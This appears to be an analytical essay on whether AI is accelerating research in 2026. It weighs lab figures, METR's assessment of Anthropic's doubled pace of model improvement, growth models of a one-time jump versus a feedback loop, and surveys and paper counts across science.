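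Reach can also rise more in one field than in another. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and OpenAI had a formal version of the local smoothing proof a day after its models found the proof. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had no comparable way to learn whether an experiment was worth running.

It is harder to tell whether discovery in mathematics has sped up permanently. Open problems had accumulated for decades, so a more capable AI would solve many of them soon after its release, even if it then ran out of problems it could solve. Several generations of AI appeared during 2026, and a quick series of jumps would look much like a lasting increase in speed. AI companies, not mathematicians, produce the new generations, so this speed-up depends mainly on progress outside mathematics. Even the matrix result may not help AI much in return, because a method that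 saves steps on very large matrices can be slower at the sizes computers use in practice.

Of the two autumn results, the one on matrix multiplication ends progress on its measure, because nobody can lower the exponent any further, however capable AI becomes. The other, the local smoothing proof, gives mathematicians a new result to build on. If such proofs often make other problems solvable, a single jump could also speed up later discoveries, which the apple-picking model assumes cannot happen.

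Testing one unchanged AI system over several months could show whether it gives research a one-time jump, by solving problems already within its reach, or a lasting faster rate. Mathematicians could give it the same long list of open problems every month, with the same budget, and add new problems as they arose. If it solved 40 problems in the first month, ten in the second and two in the third, its main contribution would be a one-time jump. If it kept solving problems at a similar rate, including new ones that its own proofs had made approachable, the faster rate would not depend on the release of a new system.

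## Observation of AI laboratories and of science at large

Most of the experiments above covered a single task or contest over hours or days. AI laboratories also publish figures on how they use AI in their everyday work, and in 2026 METR examined one of these laboratories from the inside. Many of the published figures count activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent time, and a few measure how fast the technology is improving. Very few show how the speed-up changes over time, which matters most in the long run.

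### Code, agent hours and delegated tasks

Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing cited in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026). In the third quarter, engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

In July, METR (2026) estimated how an earlier, eightfold rise in code would affect research output. If coding had taken half of a researcher's time, and research output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code, eight times as much code gives 2.8 times as much research. By the same formula, 45 times as much code gives 6.7 times as much research. Both results depend on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, and exclude any help with other tasks, which would raise them. But The Decoder reports that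 human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so some of the extra code may be waiting for a reviewer.

Anthropic also estimates how much of its research Claude leads, which is one of three indicators described in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy of categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February. It did no category of work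 with full autonomy, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent.

The rise from 1 to 26 percent measures how far automation has spread, not how much time it saves. One better model could move many tasks from collaborative to AI-led within weeks, even if each then took only slightly less time. If AI-led tasks make up 26 percent of working time and tasks can't replace one another, finishing the AI-led ones instantly would make research at most 1.35 times as fast. Any much larger gain would have to come mainly from the tasks that people and Claude still share.

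OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides its evidence into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs include an index of model capability, as well as lines of code changed and the number of experiments, which measure activity rather than output. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run models.

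Doubling the success rate can more than double the time saved. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person has to redo every failure from scratch. At a success rate of 23 percent, the average task takes 2.8 hours with the agent, a saving of 6 percent. At 46 percent, it takes 2.1 hours, a saving of 29 percent. If checking took an hour and a half, the agent would lose time at either rate. OpenAI's figure shows that the agents improved, but the speed-up also depends on how long people spend checking the agents' work.

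OpenAI reported in September that its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human working day. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this figure measures how long the agents ran, not how many experiments succeeded or how much the models improved.

### What researchers report about themselves

Surveys come closer to measuring how the speed-up changes. In a METR survey of AI use (METR, 2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. Their median estimate of speed was higher, at three times as fast, but METR treats speed as an overestimate of value because people may use AI for extra work that matters less.

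By respondents' estimates, the gain rose by just over half in the first year and would rise by a quarter in the second. An annual improvement of a quarter across all research would easily exceed the 5 percent needed to hold American growth steady with a constant number of researchers. But only the 2026 figure describes the present, since respondents recalled the 2025 figure from memory and forecast the 2027 one. Earlier trials found that programmers judged their own gains poorly. In May, METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

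In November, METR tried a more direct method, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). In this pilot, people randomly assigned to Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older model, Opus 4.6. The pilot thus measured a 1.8-fold increase in the speed-up from AI, though on a single programming task.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

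METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on the speed of progress. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Scores on METR's main measure, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the numbers.

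The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR analysed the data in other ways, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR said the figure may have fallen because earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Overall, METR judged that models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Progress on work without clear answers could be slower.

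METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to weigh it. The redacted evidence may make the case stronger, but METR's description doesn't suggest that it is conclusive.

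Earlier estimates were lower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites estimates of 1.5 or more and about 1.7 from documents for two of Anthropic's models. The successive estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 cover overlapping periods, and the latest was higher because it included new internal models. They therefore don't show that the speed-up was growing week by week.

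In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was making research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress at a doubled pace, although the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no scientific importance. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on expected progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

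Cotra calculates that for AI to double the pace of overall progress, it must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Capability depends on both better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to finding better algorithms, the labour speed-up must be the square of that, or four to nine times. After allowing for the easy improvements already used up, Cotra estimates that the labour speed-up needed now is about ten times.

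Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The match with Cotra's estimate is weaker support than it looks, because METR distrusts such surveys and the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. The calculation also assumes that AI, rather than extra computing power for experiments, caused most of the acceleration.

### Other causes of the doubled pace

Anthropic's progress seems to have started speeding up before AI could have contributed much. METR thinks other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic also attributed a large jump in spring 2026, when it released Mythos Preview, to human research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the company interviewed the people responsible, who said they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time.

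*nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that training models to reason through problems step by step could explain the whole acceleration. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started this training. Nobody credited AI agents for that, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models began improving faster by a similar factor about a year later, and progress at each company was roughly linear before and after the change. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

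This explanation fits Epoch AI's finding that, on three of four measures, reasoning models had both a one-time jump in performance and a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth showed no acceleration. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, months before its own trend changed. The explanation therefore works only if Anthropic expanded this kind of training much later.

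An industry can also appear to accelerate when no company in it does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, combined growth increased from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and to an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Charts that track the best model from any company can mislead in a similar way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

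The index scores fit more than one pattern. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and no other change, but the internal models rule that out. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, and a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also matched the data well. If so, some of the doubling was a one-time gain, and the lasting increase in pace was smaller.

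Staff and computing power also grew over the period. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration. But METR's claim doesn't cover the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that counting this extra computing power cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half.

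Tadepalli uses a formula that Ryan Greenblatt proposed in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. In it, software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

Doubling progress through labour alone requires 3.5 times as much labour. If computing for experiments grows in proportion to labour, doubling both is enough, and labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain. Multiplying METR's 80 percent by that share gives about 44 percent for AI.

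Epoch AI reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded their computing faster than the world's total supply has grown because they started with a small share of it. That share can't keep rising forever. If part of the doubled pace comes from this expansion, AI assistance would have to improve even faster to maintain that pace once the expansion slows.

### A one-time gain or a feedback loop

The growth models predict very different rates of progress after a year of doubled progress. Suppose λ is 1 and a laboratory's research staff grow 2.4-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimated for leading laboratories. Suppose also that each point on the capability index represents the same percentage improvement in the technology. The table shows how fast progress would be in each of three years, compared with the old trend.

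| What caused the doubled pace | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 3.4-fold speed-up of research | 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| Tools that improve 2.4-fold a year through outside work | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Weak feedback, with r at 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Strong feedback, with r at 1 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 11 |

In the first row, research has to become 3.4 times as productive because the benefit is already fading during the first year. The second and third rows assume that growth has settled at its long-run rate. Weak feedback can hold the pace at double the old one because staff numbers keep growing. If they did not, progress would gradually slow at an r of 0.5. When staff numbers grow, feedback multiplies the long-run pace by 1/(1 − r), so an r of 0.5 would keep progress twice as fast. Progress would not keep accelerating, even though AI was helping to build its successors.

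A first-year reading of 2.0 fits all four rows, so METR's assessment can't show which one describes Anthropic. The year to October 2027 should be more informative. A pace near 1.25 times the old trend would suggest a fixed speed-up, and a pace well above 2 would suggest strong feedback, provided that neither hiring nor computing had changed much. If staff had grown by only 23 percent a year, the sector average, a fixed speed-up would fade more slowly and still give a pace of 1.7 in the second year. An estimate as uncertain as METR's could just about distinguish 1.25 from 2, but not 1.7 from 2.

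If the pace stayed at 2, it would still be unclear whether outside work or the laboratory's own progress was improving the tools. This is hard to observe because an AI company builds many of its own research tools. A laboratory could run one test by keeping some teams on an older model for several months. If they fell steadily further behind teams with the newest models, continuing improvement in the tools would be an important part of the speed-up. Repeating METR's fixed-task test with each new model would show the same thing sooner, but only for that kind of task.

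The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, takes the evidence as a sign that acceleration has begun and will continue. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the contributors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the contributor with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is the estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

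This forecast holds only if the speed-up keeps growing, as in the last row of the table, or AI takes over most of the remaining research tasks sooner than a steady pace would suggest. The rapid rise in the share of work that Claude leads is some evidence for the second. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

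On the sceptical reading, Anthropic's trend steepened once, largely for reasons that had already affected OpenAI, and has been roughly straight since. A straight line at twice the old slope would still mean very fast progress, but it gives no reason to expect another doubling. This reading currently explains the earlier part of the acceleration better than the forecast does. It is harder to reconcile with METR's judgment that AI now accounts for most of the faster pace. That judgment rests on evidence that neither side can examine.

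### Scientists' time and software releases

Outside the AI laboratories, the reported gains are much smaller. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Nearly half used it every day. If a scientist works 40 hours a week and AI saves seven of them, the same work takes 33 hours, a speed-up of about 1.2. If all American research sped up permanently by that much, the technology level would eventually rise by about 6 percent, assuming a β of 3.1. That is equivalent to three and a half years of growth.

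About 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. A longer backlog doesn't lead to more discoveries unless laboratories test more hypotheses or get better at choosing which to test. The survey recorded each scientist's impression only once, so it can't show whether the figure of seven hours is rising.

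Software offers a more objective comparison, because both the work and the product leave a public record. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. MIT Sloan's article on their findings, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), adds that downloads did not rise to match. At the upper end, 2.8 times as much coding produced 1.3 times as many releases, so each release involved more than twice as much coding as before.

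One would expect those figures if coding made up just over a third of the work behind a release and the rest went no faster. Programmers may instead have put more into each release, or AI may have written longer code for the same functions. Whatever the explanation, the gap between activity and finished products is a good reason not to treat Anthropic's 45-fold increase in code as a similar increase in research.

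### Papers per author

Several studies have examined how AI affects the number of papers scientists write. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of AI writing in abstracts on three large preprint sites, where researchers post work before formal publication. They used the first abstract with such signs to date each author's adoption of language models, then compared the author's later output with that of similar authors who showed no sign of using them. Adopters then posted about a third more papers on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50% more on the sites for biology and social science.

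The method may exaggerate the effect, because someone who is about to write several papers is more likely to have one of them flagged. More papers also do not necessarily mean more discoveries. More complex writing went with a better chance of journal publication among papers written without AI but a worse chance among those that used it, so polished prose was no longer a sign of careful work.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026) covers a longer period and a broader range of AI methods, including ones much older than language models. In about 41 million papers, scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Much of that difference could arise because productive scientists adopt new methods sooner. Research that used AI also covered a range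 of topics about 5 percent narrower than other research. If AI draws scientists towards the same problems, they will duplicate one another's work more often, and total progress will rise by less than individual output.

Growth in the total number of arXiv papers can also accelerate because more authors adopt an AI tool, even if the tool doesn't improve. Suppose each author who adopts a language model writes a third more papers from then on, and this gain stays fixed. If adoption rises from zero to all authors over five years, total output grows about 6 percentage points a year faster during that period, then returns to its old growth rate.

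Policy changes also affect submission totals. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, because AI had made them quick to write. A fall in submissions after that date could therefore reflect stricter screening rather than slower research.

Following individual authors would avoid some of these problems. If people who started using language models in 2023 kept increasing their lead over similar authors who didn't use them, the speed-up would be growing, at least as measured by papers. If their lead stayed at about a third, the speed-up would be fixed, and any acceleration in the total number of papers would end once most authors had adopted the tools.
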